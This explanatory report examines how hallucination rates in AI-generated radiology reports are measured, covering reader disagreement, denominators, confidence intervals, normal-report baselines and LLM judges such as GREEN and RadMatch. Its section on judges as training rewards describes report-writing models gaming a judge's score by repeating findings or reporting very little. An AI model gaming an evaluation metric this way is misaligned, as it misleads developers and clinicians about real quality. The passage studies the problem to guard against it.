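Kim and colleagues found much weaker agreement on text about patients. They gave five language models 20 written case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked the models to put events in order, explain laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked the hallucinations, assigned each to one of 11 types and graded its risk from 0 to 5.

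The team measured overlap with a version of the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two readers share by the number that at least one of them gave. The average was 0.27 for hallucination type and 0.35 for risk level. In the kappa example above, at least one reader marked 15 reports and both marked 5 of those, an overlap of 0.33.

Kim and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but the term means little unless we know the measure. Unlike kappa, the Jaccard index excludes reports that both readers leave unmarked and does not correct for chance, so a value of 0.35 on one is not equivalent to 0.35 on the other.

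One of their examples shows how overlap can be low even when every clinician raises a valid objection. GPT-4o had written a timeline for a man with leg weakness, bruising and loose teeth. One clinician objected that it left out his gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation that was crucial to the diagnosis. A second objected to its handling of two earlier visits to the doctor, and a third to findings that it placed at the wrong time. The clinicians assigned these problems to three different types. The missing operation went under "other" because the named types covered false or unsupported statements but not omissions.

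### Why experts disagree

Experts can see the same error but apply different thresholds for clinical significance. One radiologist might want a follow-up scan for an invented nodule that another would ignore. The CT results suggest that these different thresholds explain much of the disagreement, because the radiologists agreed much better on the number of hallucinations than on the number of significant errors.

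Experts can also disagree about whether extra detail is an error. In *Preliminary assessment of automated radiology report generation with generative pre-trained transformers* (2023), Nakaura, Yoshida and colleagues gave early GPT models a few facts about each of 28 CT patients, such as age, sex, and lesion location and size. The models turned these into full reports. In one case, GPT-4 mentioned calcification in a kidney tumor, although the input did not.

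Two readers graded the reports on a four-point scale. The team measured their agreement using weighted kappa, which penalizes a one-point difference less than a three-point difference. Kappa was 0.72 for grammar and readability, 0.59 for image findings, 0.46 for the impression and 0.41 for the differential diagnosis. Agreement was weakest on the impression and the differential diagnosis, which call for the most clinical judgment.

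Health Imaging's *AI can generate usable radiology reports, but it requires a human touch* says the researchers attributed some of the disagreement to the added details. One reader may have seen them as an improvement and the other as hallucinations. A written definition would have settled this. If a hallucination is anything the input doesn't support, the calcification is one, even if it is true or would make the report more useful.

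Graders' training and specialty may also affect their grades. The abstract of Nakaura and colleagues' paper describes both readers as board-certified radiologists, but the methods section lists one board-certified radiologist and one resident. In *ReXamine-Global* (2024), a study of automated scores, the graders were an internal medicine physician and a radiology resident. An internist may be better at judging which errors would change treatment, while a radiologist may be better at judging which differences in wording are trivial.

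Each of these two graders assessed 120 reports that the other did not see, and both assessed another 10 to measure agreement. With only 10 shared reports, one changed verdict moves raw agreement by ten percentage points. If one grader was stricter, the reports that person graded would also look worse, even if their quality was the same.

Less experienced readers may miss more errors. Wang and colleagues gave three radiologists 300 reports containing 335 known errors. The radiologist with ten years of experience found and correctly classified 67% of them, the one with six years 53%, and the one with three years 45%. Three people are too few to establish a trend, but the gap is large enough that organizers should not treat readers as interchangeable.

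### Reducing disagreement

Training cases let readers discover their differences before the actual grading begins. The readers grade the same few reports separately, compare their marks and agree on how to handle the disputed ones. Wang and colleagues trained their three radiologists on the definitions and had them practice on five reports, which were left out of the results. The wide gap that remained between the readers suggests five reports are not enough, at least when readers differ so much in experience. Borderline cases are the most useful for practice, since obvious errors won't show where each reader's threshold lies.

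Written rules help most when they replace a judgment with something a reader can check, like the 6 mm limit for lung nodules. A definition such as "could lead to inappropriate decisions" still requires the reader to make a judgment. Kim and colleagues gave their annotators definitions and examples for every type and risk level and answered questions during the work, but overlap was still low. It might have been even lower without this help, but they did not test a group that went without it.

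If readers still disagree, they can discuss each disputed case until they reach a consensus, or another expert can decide, which is called adjudication. The organizers can also average the readers' counts or report each reader's result separately.

Averaging works well for error counts because it evens out strict and lenient readers, but it works badly for severity. If one reader grades an invented finding as harmless (0) and another as potentially fatal (5), the average of 2.5 matches neither reader's opinion.

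Consensus is a sensible way to choose a final label, and discussion can correct obvious oversights. But the final label doesn't show whether the readers agreed from the start or, if they disagreed, who gave way. A resident may defer to a senior colleague even when the resident is right.

The Kunming study shows how much uncertainty a consensus figure can hide. After discussion, the two radiologists concluded that 4,431 reports (4.6%) contained an error. Their agreement figures imply that both had originally marked the same 3,800 or so reports, and that only one had marked about 2,000 others. Counting only the reports both had marked would have given an error rate of about 4.0%, while counting every report either had marked would have given about 6.0%. Readers can calculate this range only because Wang and colleagues published the pre-discussion agreement figures, which many studies do not.

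The range could be much wider for severity, where initial agreement is often lower. Organizers should therefore have readers grade independently first and keep those original grades after any discussion. They should publish agreement on whether errors exist separately from agreement on whether they matter, along with the number of disputed cases. They can also report each reader's own rate without any extra grading, as the MRI2Rep study did for its two readers.

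A majority vote among three readers has the same problem as consensus, and it always discards a mark that only one reader made. In the Seoul study by Lim and colleagues, a majority vote would have reduced AIRead's hallucination rate to zero, because only one reader appears to have marked each of the four reports involved. That would be correct if those readers were mistaken, but wrong if they had noticed something the other two missed. The only way to find out is to look at the four reports again.

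## Turning the marks into a hallucination rate

Organizers can calculate a hallucination rate per report, per sentence or per finding, and the same marks can produce rates that differ severalfold depending on which they choose.

Suppose a model writes 10 reports containing 60 sentences and 80 findings in total. The graders mark 12 findings as hallucinated. These 12 appear in 11 sentences, because two share a sentence, and in 4 reports. Three of the 12 are clinically significant, and those three appear in 2 reports.

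| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a hallucination | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Sentences with a hallucination | 11 ÷ 60 | 18% |
| Findings that are hallucinated | 12 ÷ 80 | 15% |
| Hallucinations per report | 12 ÷ 10 | 1.2 |
| Reports with a significant hallucination | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |

All five figures are correct. A radiologist who has to check the drafts would want to know that 40% need a correction, while a hospital's safety committee would care more about the 20%. The average of 1.2 is useful for estimating editing work, but it doesn't show that six reports had no hallucinations and the other four averaged three each.

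The 74.4% from the Aachen study is the share of answers with at least one mistake, so it is comparable to the 40% here, not the 15%.

### Report length

A rate per report penalizes thorough models, much as ReXVal's raw error counts do. If each finding had an independent 15% chance of being hallucinated, at least one hallucination would appear in 28% of reports with two findings, 73% of reports with eight, and 96% of reports with 20. The invented reports average eight findings each, but only 40% of them contain a hallucination because the hallucinations cluster in a few reports.

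Rates per sentence or per finding have the opposite weakness, because a model can lower them by padding its reports. If the model added two true sentences such as "No pneumothorax" to each of the 10 reports, the sentence rate would fall from 18% to 14% and the finding rate from 15% to 12%, even though the reports would still contain the same 12 hallucinations. Evaluators can guard against both problems by publishing a rate per report and a rate per finding, along with the average number of findings.

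### Rates per sentence and per report

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to calculate both kinds of rate for two older models. Each model wrote reports on the same 208 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, and GPT-4 compared every sentence with the radiologist's report.

| Model | Hallucinated sentences | Share of sentences | Per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 522 of 1,428 | 37% | 2.5 |
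| RaDialog | 644 of 1,355 | 48% | 3.1 |

GPT-4 counted a sentence as hallucinated if it got a detail wrong, such as the severity or location of a real abnormality. But it accepted statements that something was normal, even if the reference didn't mention it. The rate therefore depends on what a model writes about. Among MedVersa's sentences on tubes, pacemakers and other devices, 77% were hallucinated, compared with 18% of those on the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Many sentences about the pleura probably report normal findings, such as "no pleural effusion," which are hard to get wrong under this rule.

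These shares assume that two column headings in the paper's breakdown by topic are swapped. As printed, the breakdown would put MedVersa's overall rate at 70%, which contradicts the paper's other figures.

Three clinicians checked GPT-4's labels on 547 sentences and agreed with 84% of them. The clinicians marked 226 sentences as unsupported and GPT-4 marked 221, so the errors in the two directions almost canceled out. This makes the overall rate more trustworthy than the label on any one sentence. Both the clinicians and GPT-4 checked the sentences against the reference reports, not the images.

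RadFlag is meant to catch hallucinations when there is no reference. The model writes a report, then writes 10 more about the same X-ray with more randomness. GPT-4 counts how many of the 10 support each sentence in the original report, and RadFlag flags the sentences with little support. For MedVersa, 73% of the flagged sentences were hallucinated, but RadFlag caught only 28% of all hallucinated sentences.

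Zhang and colleagues also suggest withholding reports with several flagged sentences. Of MedVersa's 208 reports, 57 had at least two and averaged 4.2 hallucinations, while the other 151 averaged 1.9. A developer who withheld the 57 could announce a drop from 2.5 to 1.9 hallucinations per report, although the model would be no better at reading X-rays. Withholding doubtful reports may be good for patients, but the hallucination rate then needs to be given with the number of reports withheld.

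### How the mix of questions and patients changes a rate

In HalluCXR, the hallucination rate is the share of answers in which a keyword program found a fabrication or an omission, and it ranged from 61.9% to 82.3%. Wang and Li asked the models to describe each chest X-ray, say whether one particular finding was present, and give a differential diagnosis.

They also estimated the share of answers that contained a severe hallucination, meaning one that could lead to the wrong treatment or a missed finding. The estimates ranged from 36.4% to 80.2%. Gemini judged severity for five of the models, but GPT-5.1's figure came from the keyword program because GPT-5.1 was a second judge of the others.

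| Model | Description | Yes/no question | Differential diagnosis | All answers | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 61.9% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% | 67.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% | 71.1% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% | 71.2% | 43.0% |
| InternVL2 | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% | 76.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% | 82.3% | 80.2% |

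The rate for all answers is the average of the rates for the three prompts. Without the yes/no question, Gemini 3 Flash's rate would be 96% instead of 71%.

The low rates on the yes/no question are misleading. The finding was present in 79% of these questions, so a model that always said yes would be wrong only 21% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 3 Flash usually said yes, which gave them the two lowest rates even though they were barely better than chance at telling present findings from absent ones. Qwen2-VL usually said no, so most of its errors were omissions. Answering no so often gave it the highest overall rate, although its rate for describing X-rays was the third lowest.

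The overall hallucination rate also depends on the mix of patients. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 have nearly the same overall rate on a set of X-rays of which only 18% were normal. On the normal X-rays, the keyword program found hallucinations in 89.1% of Gemini's answers and 54.0% of GPT-5.1's. At a clinic where 70% of X-rays were normal, the overall rates would be about 83% for Gemini and 60% for GPT-5.1, if each model's rates on normal and abnormal X-rays stayed the same.

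Wang and Li conclude that normal X-rays lead to the most severe hallucinations, with 51.9% rated severe, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% for the other groups of X-rays. These figures appear to be shares of the hallucinations in each group. The conclusion depends on that denominator, because as a share of answers, severe hallucinations were more common on X-rays with one abnormality than on normal ones for four of the six models.

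Long answers were much more likely to contain hallucinations. Answers with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without. However, much of this gap comes from the prompts, since yes/no questions produced answers that were short and less often wrong. Among the yes/no answers, length did not help predict which ones contained a hallucination.

Humans checked only a small part of these results. Two co-authors with training in clinical informatics reviewed 250 answers and settled disagreements by discussion. The keyword program agreed well with them (kappa 0.87), but Gemini did not (kappa 0.15). Of the 210 answers that both Gemini and the humans judged, the humans found no hallucination in 38, but Gemini reported one in 34 of those. Wang and Li attribute the low kappa to how few clean answers there were. Kappa does fall in such cases, but that doesn't explain why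 Gemini rejected nearly all of the clean answers.

The check on severity was also lenient. Gemini and the humans were within one level of each other on 97.1% of the answers compared, but the scale has only three levels, so they could fail only if one chose the lowest level and the other chose the highest.

Another problem with the severe rates is that LLaVA-NeXT's (74.7%) is higher than its overall hallucination rate (67.1%), even though any answer with a severe hallucination also contains a hallucination. This is possible only because different methods produced the two figures. Neither range should be called an expert-graded hallucination rate.

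### Several marks on the same patient

A confidence interval shows how much a rate might vary by chance if someone repeated the study with different patients. The usual formula assumes that the observations are independent. But if three readers grade the same 100 reports, their 300 reads are not independent, because a report with an obvious hallucination will probably get three marks. The effective number of reads is roughly:

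> Effective reads = total reads ÷ (1 + (readers per report − 1) × correlation between readers)

The Seoul readers had a kappa of about 0.67 for hallucinations, which can be used in place of the correlation. The 300 reads would then provide about as much information as 128 independent ones (300 ÷ 2.34). Adding readers helps correct individual readers' mistakes but isn't a substitute for adding patients.

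The same problem affects HalluCXR. Wang and Li give a 95% interval of 60.0% to 63.8% for BiomedCLIP, which is what the usual formula gives for 2,568 independent answers. But the X-rays came from only 220 patients, and BiomedCLIP's answers to two of the three prompts were identical. If each patient counted as a single observation, the interval would be about 55% to 68%. The right interval is probably between the two.

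Many evaluations can come from few cases. The maker's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) cites an independent 2025 evaluation in which 113 participants made 2,840 evaluations of 117 cases. That is about 24 evaluations per case, so the number of cases limits how far the results generalize.

Findings in the same report are not independent either. Suppose each of the 10 invented reports has eight findings, and the four affected reports have five, four, two and one hallucinations. The 15% rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points if we treat the 80 findings as independent, but about 15 points if we allow for clustering within reports. Ten reports are too few to calculate either margin exactly, but the wider one better reflects the uncertainty.

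A cluster bootstrap handles both kinds of dependence. A program draws patients at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each patient's reports and marks together. It calculates the rate, repeats the process many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Corbière and colleagues did this with 2,000 draws, sampling by imaging study. To compare two systems, they calculated the difference in each draw. This works better than comparing two separate intervals because both systems interpreted the same studies.

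### Small counts

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty even when the reads are independent. If 4 of 10 reports contain a hallucination, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 74%.

Finding no hallucinations in a sample of reports does not prove that a model is safe. Suppose graders find none in 100 reports. A model that hallucinated in 3% of its reports would still produce 100 clean ones about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048), so the 95% upper bound on the hallucination rate is about 3%. When no hallucinations are found, this bound is approximately three divided by the number of reports, so lowering it to 0.3% would take about 1,000 clean reports.

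This calculation assumes that the reports come from different patients and that graders catch every hallucination. If graders catch only half, the upper bound doubles to about 6%. NeuroFusion, the brain tumor system, made no critical errors in nine cases, but by the same calculation it could still make them in up to 28% of cases.

### Radiologists' reports as a baseline

To calculate a baseline rate for radiologists' reports, graders have to check both those reports and the AI reports against the images. If the radiologists' reports are also the reference, each one will match itself perfectly.

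Schwartz and colleagues had their radiologists do this. In the similar MAIRA-X comparison, 12.3% of the model's sentences had errors, and the rate for the original reports was nearly as high. A reader who saw only the model's rate might have blamed the model for all of it.

Graders should apply the same rules to reports written by radiologists and by models. If they excuse a vague statement in a radiologist's report but mark the same statement in a model's report as a hallucination, the comparison is unfair.

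### A report that calls everything normal

A fixed report that describes everything as normal is an even simpler baseline. Corbière and colleagues built one for each of seven collections of scans, using common wording from normal reports in the training data, and assigned it to every patient in that collection.

Such a template is useless to a patient with a disease, but it rarely contains hallucinations. On abdominal CTs from the Merlin-CT collection, it had no unsupported significant findings but conveyed only 1% of the significant findings in the references. A ranking by hallucination rate alone would put it first. Corbière and colleagues therefore compared the total number of significant errors per report, including missed findings.

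| Collection | Normal template | Best model | Models statistically better than the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | 2.53 | 2.08 | 3 of 10 |
| CheXpert Plus (chest X-ray) | 2.98 | 2.19 | 3 of 10 |
| IU-Xray (chest X-ray) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0 of 10 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | 2.11 | 1.67 | 2 of 11 |
| CTRG-Chest (chest CT) | 2.39 | 2.63 | 0 of 10 |
| Merlin-CT (abdominal CT) | 5.34 | 5.38 | 0 of 10 |
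| AMOS-MM (abdominal and pelvic CT) | 2.41 | 2.79 | 0 of 10 |

A run is a test of one model on one collection. In 38 of the 41 CT runs, the model made a statistically higher number of significant errors than the template. The model matched the template in one CT run and did better in two. On chest X-rays, several models beat the template, including CheXagent-2, CheXOne and MAIRA-2.

A model beats the template only if it corrects more missed findings than it adds unsupported ones. On AMOS-MM, NV-Reason-CT reduced missed findings per report from 2.41 to 2.24 but added 0.55 unsupported ones, for a total of 2.79 errors.

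Some models seem to report what is common in their training data regardless of the image. Merlin reported a hysterectomy, the removal of the uterus, in 84% of the Merlin-CT studies, and in 86% of those whose reference described a prostate. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the chest CTs whose reference mentioned it and 49% of those whose reference didn't. For NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%. Evaluators can make this comparison for any common finding to detect a failure that an overall rate would not show.

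The comparison with the template can reasonably be questioned because it counts a missed finding and an unsupported one equally, while a hospital might consider a missed finding worse. If unsupported findings counted half as much as missed ones, seven of the 41 CT runs would beat the template. If they counted a quarter as much, 13 would, which is still a minority.

Some unsupported findings may be true findings that the radiologist left out of the report. This could easily change the result on Merlin-CT, where the best model would tie with the template if only 3% of its unsupported findings were not errors. On CTRG-Chest and AMOS-MM, the share would have to be 43% and 69%, respectively, which is much less plausible.

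In 27 of the 41 CT runs, the model had not trained on the collection it was tested on, and all 27 did worse than the template. Of the other 14 runs, 11 did worse. The first 27 are a fair test for a hospital that plans to use a model on its own patients, but they don't show what the models can do at their best.

Finally, a language model counted these errors, not radiologists, and the totals depend on the model used. On the same RadEvalExpert reports, the average number of significant errors ranged from 2.16 to 2.63 across the models that agreed well with radiologists.

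The template's error rate also indicates how difficult a collection is. IU-Xray contains mostly normal X-rays, so even the template averages only 0.38 significant errors per report. MAIRA-2 averaged 0.37 on IU-Xray and 2.28 on MIMIC-CXR, about six times as many. A model with a low error rate on an easy collection may therefore be no better than the template.

### Errors in drafts and errors in signed reports

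If a radiologist edits an AI draft before signing it, the draft and the signed report can have different hallucination rates. Suppose radiologists delete 10 of the 12 hallucinated findings in the invented reports, and the remaining two are in the same report. The share of reports with a hallucination then falls from 40% for the model alone to 10% for the model and radiologists together.

The distinction matters for interpreting recent results for First Read, Aidoc's report drafter. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), independent radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports using a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which ones radiologists had prepared with First Read.

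| Reports with a clinically significant discrepancy | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The reviewers judged the radiologists' reports, not First Read's drafts. If a draft contained a false pneumonia and the radiologist deleted it, the error would not appear in these figures. The figures also include missed findings, so a draft that helped a radiologist notice a nodule would lower the rate. The results therefore don't measure how often First Read hallucinates.

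These results would still be encouraging if they hold up, since the signed report affects patients. But Aidoc released them itself and calls the study preliminary. There seems to be no published paper with the full methods yet, and it is unclear who funded the work. How cases were assigned is especially important. If radiologists used First Read mostly for easier scans, or if better radiologists were more likely to use it, the discrepancy rate for First Read cases would have been lower anyway.

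As of June, the FDA had not cleared First Read, and the tool's breakthrough designation for chest X-rays covered only four life-threatening findings, according to Imaging Technology News (2026).

A crossover study reduces the problem of unequal cases by comparing each radiologist's reports with and without AI on the same scans. To test the CT model *Astra* (2026), researchers had radiologists report 40 chest CTs and 40 abdominal CTs twice, once with the model's drafts and once without, at least two weeks apart. Senior radiologists then scored the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. Four radiologists reported each type of CT, which gives 320 reports per type, but these came from only 40 scans. Only one senior radiologist graded each type, so the study can't show how closely graders would agree.

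Neither design measures how many hallucinations the radiologists caught. To measure this, evaluators have to save every draft and grade it alongside the signed version. They can then report the share of hallucinations the radiologists removed and whether any that remained were clinically significant. The result would apply only to similar working conditions, because a radiologist with more time might remove more hallucinations.

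### Expert-graded rates for the newest models

Experts do not seem to have published a hallucination rate for any imaging model released in late 2026. The closest evidence is for NV-Reason-CT, released in September. Radiologists rated their agreement that its reasoning contained no speculative or unsupported statements, and the average was 4.75, between "agree" and "strongly agree" (*NV-Reason-CT*, 2026).

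This is a good rating, but no one can convert it into a hallucination rate. If raters using a five-point scale gave 19 reports a 5 and one dangerously wrong report a 1, the average would still be 4.8. The automated count by Corbière and colleagues is less favorable, with 0.38 unsupported or misstated significant findings per report on CT-RATE and 0.90 on Merlin-CT for the public version of the model.

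### What a published rate should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a hallucination rate or compare it with another:

- The definition of a hallucination, and whether graders checked the text against the images or a report.
- The raw counts behind each percentage, including the numbers of patients, reports and findings.
- The model's version, input and exact prompts, and how many cases it declined.
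- The share of normal scans and the average length of the reports.
- Who or what did the grading, and how well any automated grader agreed with experts.
- A confidence interval that allows for several marks on the same patient.
- The rates of omissions and of clinically significant hallucinations.
- The results for radiologists' reports under the same rules, and for a report that calls everything normal.
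- Whether the rate describes AI drafts or the reports that radiologists signed.

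## Using language models to count errors and checking them against experts

Expert grading is slow. Ahsan and colleagues' radiologists spent about nine hours on 16 patient-diagnosis pairs. Many evaluators now leave much of the counting to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text. One such judge, RadMatch, can score 300 pairs of CT reports in about 20 minutes on two consumer graphics cards, according to Corbière and colleagues. This speed is useful only if the judge's counts resemble radiologists' counts, so developers test judges on reports that radiologists have already graded.

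### Prompting a judge

GREEN is one of the best-known judges, and Bologna and colleagues reprint its prompt. The prompt contains the reference report, the candidate report and the six ReXVal error categories. The language model has to return an explanation, the numbers of clinically significant and insignificant errors in each category, a short description of each error, and a list of matching findings. A program then calculates a score from the model's answer.

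VERT, which Bologna and colleagues developed, uses almost the same prompt as GREEN but also asks the model for an overall accuracy score between 0 and 1. This change raised the correlation with expert judgments by up to 26% compared with GREEN's calculated score.

Which method works better depends on what the experts recorded. RaTE-Eval's radiologists rated whole passages from 0 to 5, and with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, VERT's score correlated with their ratings at 0.447, compared with 0.197 for the sum of the errors from the GREEN prompt. On RadEvalExpert, where radiologists counted errors, the summed errors correlated better, at 0.561 compared with 0.371 for VERT's score. An evaluator who wants to estimate an error count should therefore ask the model for a count rather than an overall score.

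CRIMSON also gives the model the patient's age and the reason for the exam, and has it do all the matching and grading in one step. Jev, a commercial model that Huang and colleagues tested as a judge, gets a simpler task. For each statement in one report, it estimates the probability that the other report supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it. These judgments cost less than three cents per 100 pairs of reports, not counting splitting the reports into statements.

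### RadMatch's agreement with radiologists

Researchers usually test a language model judge by running it on reports that radiologists have graded, then using Kendall's tau-b to compare how the judge and the radiologists rank the reports by number of errors. Agreement between the radiologists themselves provides a benchmark.

Corbière and colleagues tested RadMatch with Gemma 4 31B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

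| Test set and errors counted | RadMatch | Best earlier tool | Between radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.79 | 0.65 (CRIMSON) | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | 0.52 | 0.23 (CRIMSON and RadFact) | Not given |
| RadPref, significant errors | 0.63 | 0.53 (RadFact) | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.35 (CRIMSON) | 0.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, all errors | 0.53 | 0.44 (CRIMSON) | 0.69 |

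RadMatch scored 0.45 on significant CT errors and the radiologists scored 0.40, but this does not mean that RadMatch judges significance better than a radiologist. The confidence intervals overlap (0.40 to 0.50 for RadMatch and 0.31 to 0.49 for the radiologists), and the radiologists agreed so little that their score is a low standard to compare against. On the total number of CT errors, where the radiologists agreed much better, RadMatch scored well below them.

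Some of this agreement comes from comparing reports on different patients. When Corbière and colleagues compared RadEvalExpert reports only with others on the same X-ray, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

Huang and colleagues, who had no part in developing RadMatch, ran it with a different language model. On 200 RadEvalExpert reports, its tau-b for significant errors was 0.485, close to the 0.52 its developers reported and much higher than Jev's 0.259 on the same reports. For total errors in RadEvalX, the two methods were nearly equal, with 0.580 for RadMatch and 0.573 for Jev.

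In the audit of 60 studies, radiologists confirmed 98.5% of RadMatch's matches and agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were errors of some kind. But they agreed that only 75 of the 100 errors it had called significant were significant, and they upgraded 10 that it had called insignificant. They also found three significant errors that it had missed.

The radiologists therefore counted 88 significant errors in the reports, compared with RadMatch's 100. RadMatch's total was only 14% too high because its mistakes partly offset each other. It rated 25 errors too severely and missed or underrated 13 others. RadMatch did worst on abdominal CT, where the radiologists agreed with 43 of its 61 significant calls.

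The audit probably overstates RadMatch's accuracy, since the radiologists saw its answers before making their own decisions. Only one radiologist reviewed each study, so it is also unclear whether a second would have agreed.

### One prompt or several steps

RadMatch uses separate steps to split the reports, match the findings and grade each match. Corbière and colleagues compared this with giving the same model a single prompt to count the clinically significant errors.

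| Test set and errors counted | RadMatch | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| RadPref, all errors | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, all errors | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The single prompt did about as well on four of the five comparisons and better on the fifth, so someone who only wants to rank reports could use it and save a lot of computing time.

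RadMatch's separate steps produce a record that a person can check. If the single prompt returns "4," a radiologist who disagrees has to grade the whole report again. RadMatch stores the findings behind each error, so the radiologist can overrule one entry and recalculate the total. The record also separates missed findings from unsupported ones, which is necessary for measuring hallucinations.

### What correlation hides

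A judge can rank reports well and still miscount their errors. The next table gives the average number of significant errors per report in the same experiment.

| Test set | Radiologists | RadMatch | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.69 |
| RadEvalExpert | 3.94 | 2.18 | 3.43 |
| RadPref | 1.36 | 1.40 | 2.29 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 0.77 | 1.15 | 2.40 |

On RadEvalExpert, RadMatch agreed with the radiologists far better than earlier tools did, but it found 45% fewer significant errors than the radiologists did. Part of the gap may be because RadMatch counts several wrong details in one finding as a single error. On MetricEval-BodyCT, its count was about 50% too high, so the same adjustment could not correct both results.

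With the single prompt, the model's count on MetricEval-BodyCT was three times the radiologists' count of significant errors and close to their count of all errors (2.64). The model therefore seems to have mostly failed to follow the instruction to count only significant errors. The prompt's tau-b of 0.42, a rank correlation, does not show this overcounting.

A model's average error count can be correct even when its counts for individual reports are wrong. RadMatch and the radiologists both averaged 1.17 significant errors per report on ReXVal, but their counts differed by 0.69 on a typical report. RadMatch counted more errors than the radiologists on some reports and fewer on others, and these differences canceled out in the average.

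Bologna and colleagues found that most combinations of model and prompt counted too many errors on RadEvalExpert reports with fewer than six significant errors, and too few on reports with more than six. A judge that does this could still rank two systems correctly, but it would understate the difference between them. Some of this pattern is likely even with an unbiased judge, because the reports with the highest expert counts include some on which the experts counted too many.

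False alarms on clean reports, like Gemini's in HalluCXR, matter most for a hallucination rate.

Judges also have trouble with omissions. Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 plant one, two or three errors of a single type in each report, then asked several judges to count them. The judges found most of the invented findings, but every judge undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. For GPT-4.1 mini with the GREEN prompt, the correlation with the number of planted errors was 0.91 for invented findings and 0.75 for omissions. A judge with this weakness would favor a model that omits findings over one that invents them.

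### Changing the judge changes the count

Six of the language models that Corbière and colleagues tried as RadMatch's judge agreed with radiologists almost equally well on ReXVal, with tau-b values from 0.79 to 0.82. But their error counts differed. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.40 errors per report and GPT-4.1 averaged 1.62, or 16% more. If an evaluator switched judges between two tests, that difference could be mistaken for a change in the system being tested.

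A weak judge model can badly miscount errors. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, counted an average of 10.97 errors per CT report, while the other seven models averaged between 2.18 and 2.91. It often returned matches that failed RadMatch's automatic checks. If a retry doesn't fix the matches, RadMatch treats any finding still unaccounted for as unmatched, so correct findings can be counted as errors.

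Newer models and longer reasoning don't necessarily help. GPT-6 Astra had no clear advantage over an open model with 27 billion parameters in the RadMatch tests. In Bologna and colleagues' tests of the GREEN prompt, Claude Opus's results correlated with expert ratings at 0.449 on its low reasoning setting and 0.200 on its high one.

Training a judge on expert ratings helped only on reports similar to those it was trained on. Bologna and colleagues trained an open Qwen3 model on RaTE-Eval, and its correlation with expert ratings on that dataset rose to 0.578, the highest of any judge they tested. On RadEvalExpert, the correlation was only 0.185.

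The same judge can also give different answers to the same question. Huang and colleagues ran RadMatch five times on 50 pairs of reports. With their software's default settings, which add randomness to the model's answers, only 10% of the pairs got the same count every time. With the randomness turned off, 82% did. Evaluators should turn it off where possible, use the same model and version throughout a study, and name both with their published results.

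### Judges as training rewards

Developers can use a judge's score as a training reward, so that a report-writing model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Corbière and colleagues report that when the CheXalign project did this with GREEN, the model's reports became up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because it repeated itself.

GREEN gives credit for matched findings, so repeating a correct finding can raise the score without adding information. Corbière and colleagues tested this by repeating the full text of every ReXVal candidate, and the average GREEN score rose by 0.08. RadMatch's error count barely changed, because a repeated finding matches the same finding in the reference. When they instead added tentative abnormal findings, RadMatch counted 2.3 more errors per report.

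A model trained only to lower its RadMatch count might still learn another shortcut, which is to report very little, since the all-normal template had fewer significant errors than most CT models. Developers need to test a trained model with human readers or a different judge from the one used in training, because the model may have learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses.

### Judging without a reference report

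The judges described so far need a radiologist's report for comparison, but there isn't one yet when a hospital uses AI to write the first draft. RadRef, a judge for chest X-rays that Schwartz and colleagues developed, instead compares the draft with other AI models' readings of the image.

For each of 69 possible findings, a vision-language model answers two opposite questions, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Is the chest free of pneumothorax?" RadRef combines the answers into a probability that the finding is present. Asking both questions helps because a model that tends to answer yes to everything ends up near 50%. A second model writes five descriptions of the X-ray, and RadRef raises the probability if they mention the finding often enough.

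A language model then sorts the draft's statements into findings that it reports, denies or does not mention. Each finding gets a score:

> Reported: probability − 0.75
>
> Denied: 0.25 − probability
>
> Not mentioned: 0

In one real case, the models put the probability of a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) at 0.36 and that of a pneumothorax at 0.02. MAIRA-2's report listed the first as present and the second as absent, scoring −0.39 and +0.23 respectively. It did not mention a pleural effusion, which had a probability of 0.80, so it missed out on 0.05 points. RadRef then gives more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the exam and to those with a clear probability.

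The team tested RadRef on pairs of ReXVal reports about the same X-ray. When RadRef gave the two reports different scores, it rated the one with fewer errors better 73.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for GREEN and 76.9% for CRIMSON, which both had the reference report. But RadRef gave different scores in only 61.8% of pairs. If each tie counts as half right, its accuracy falls to 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

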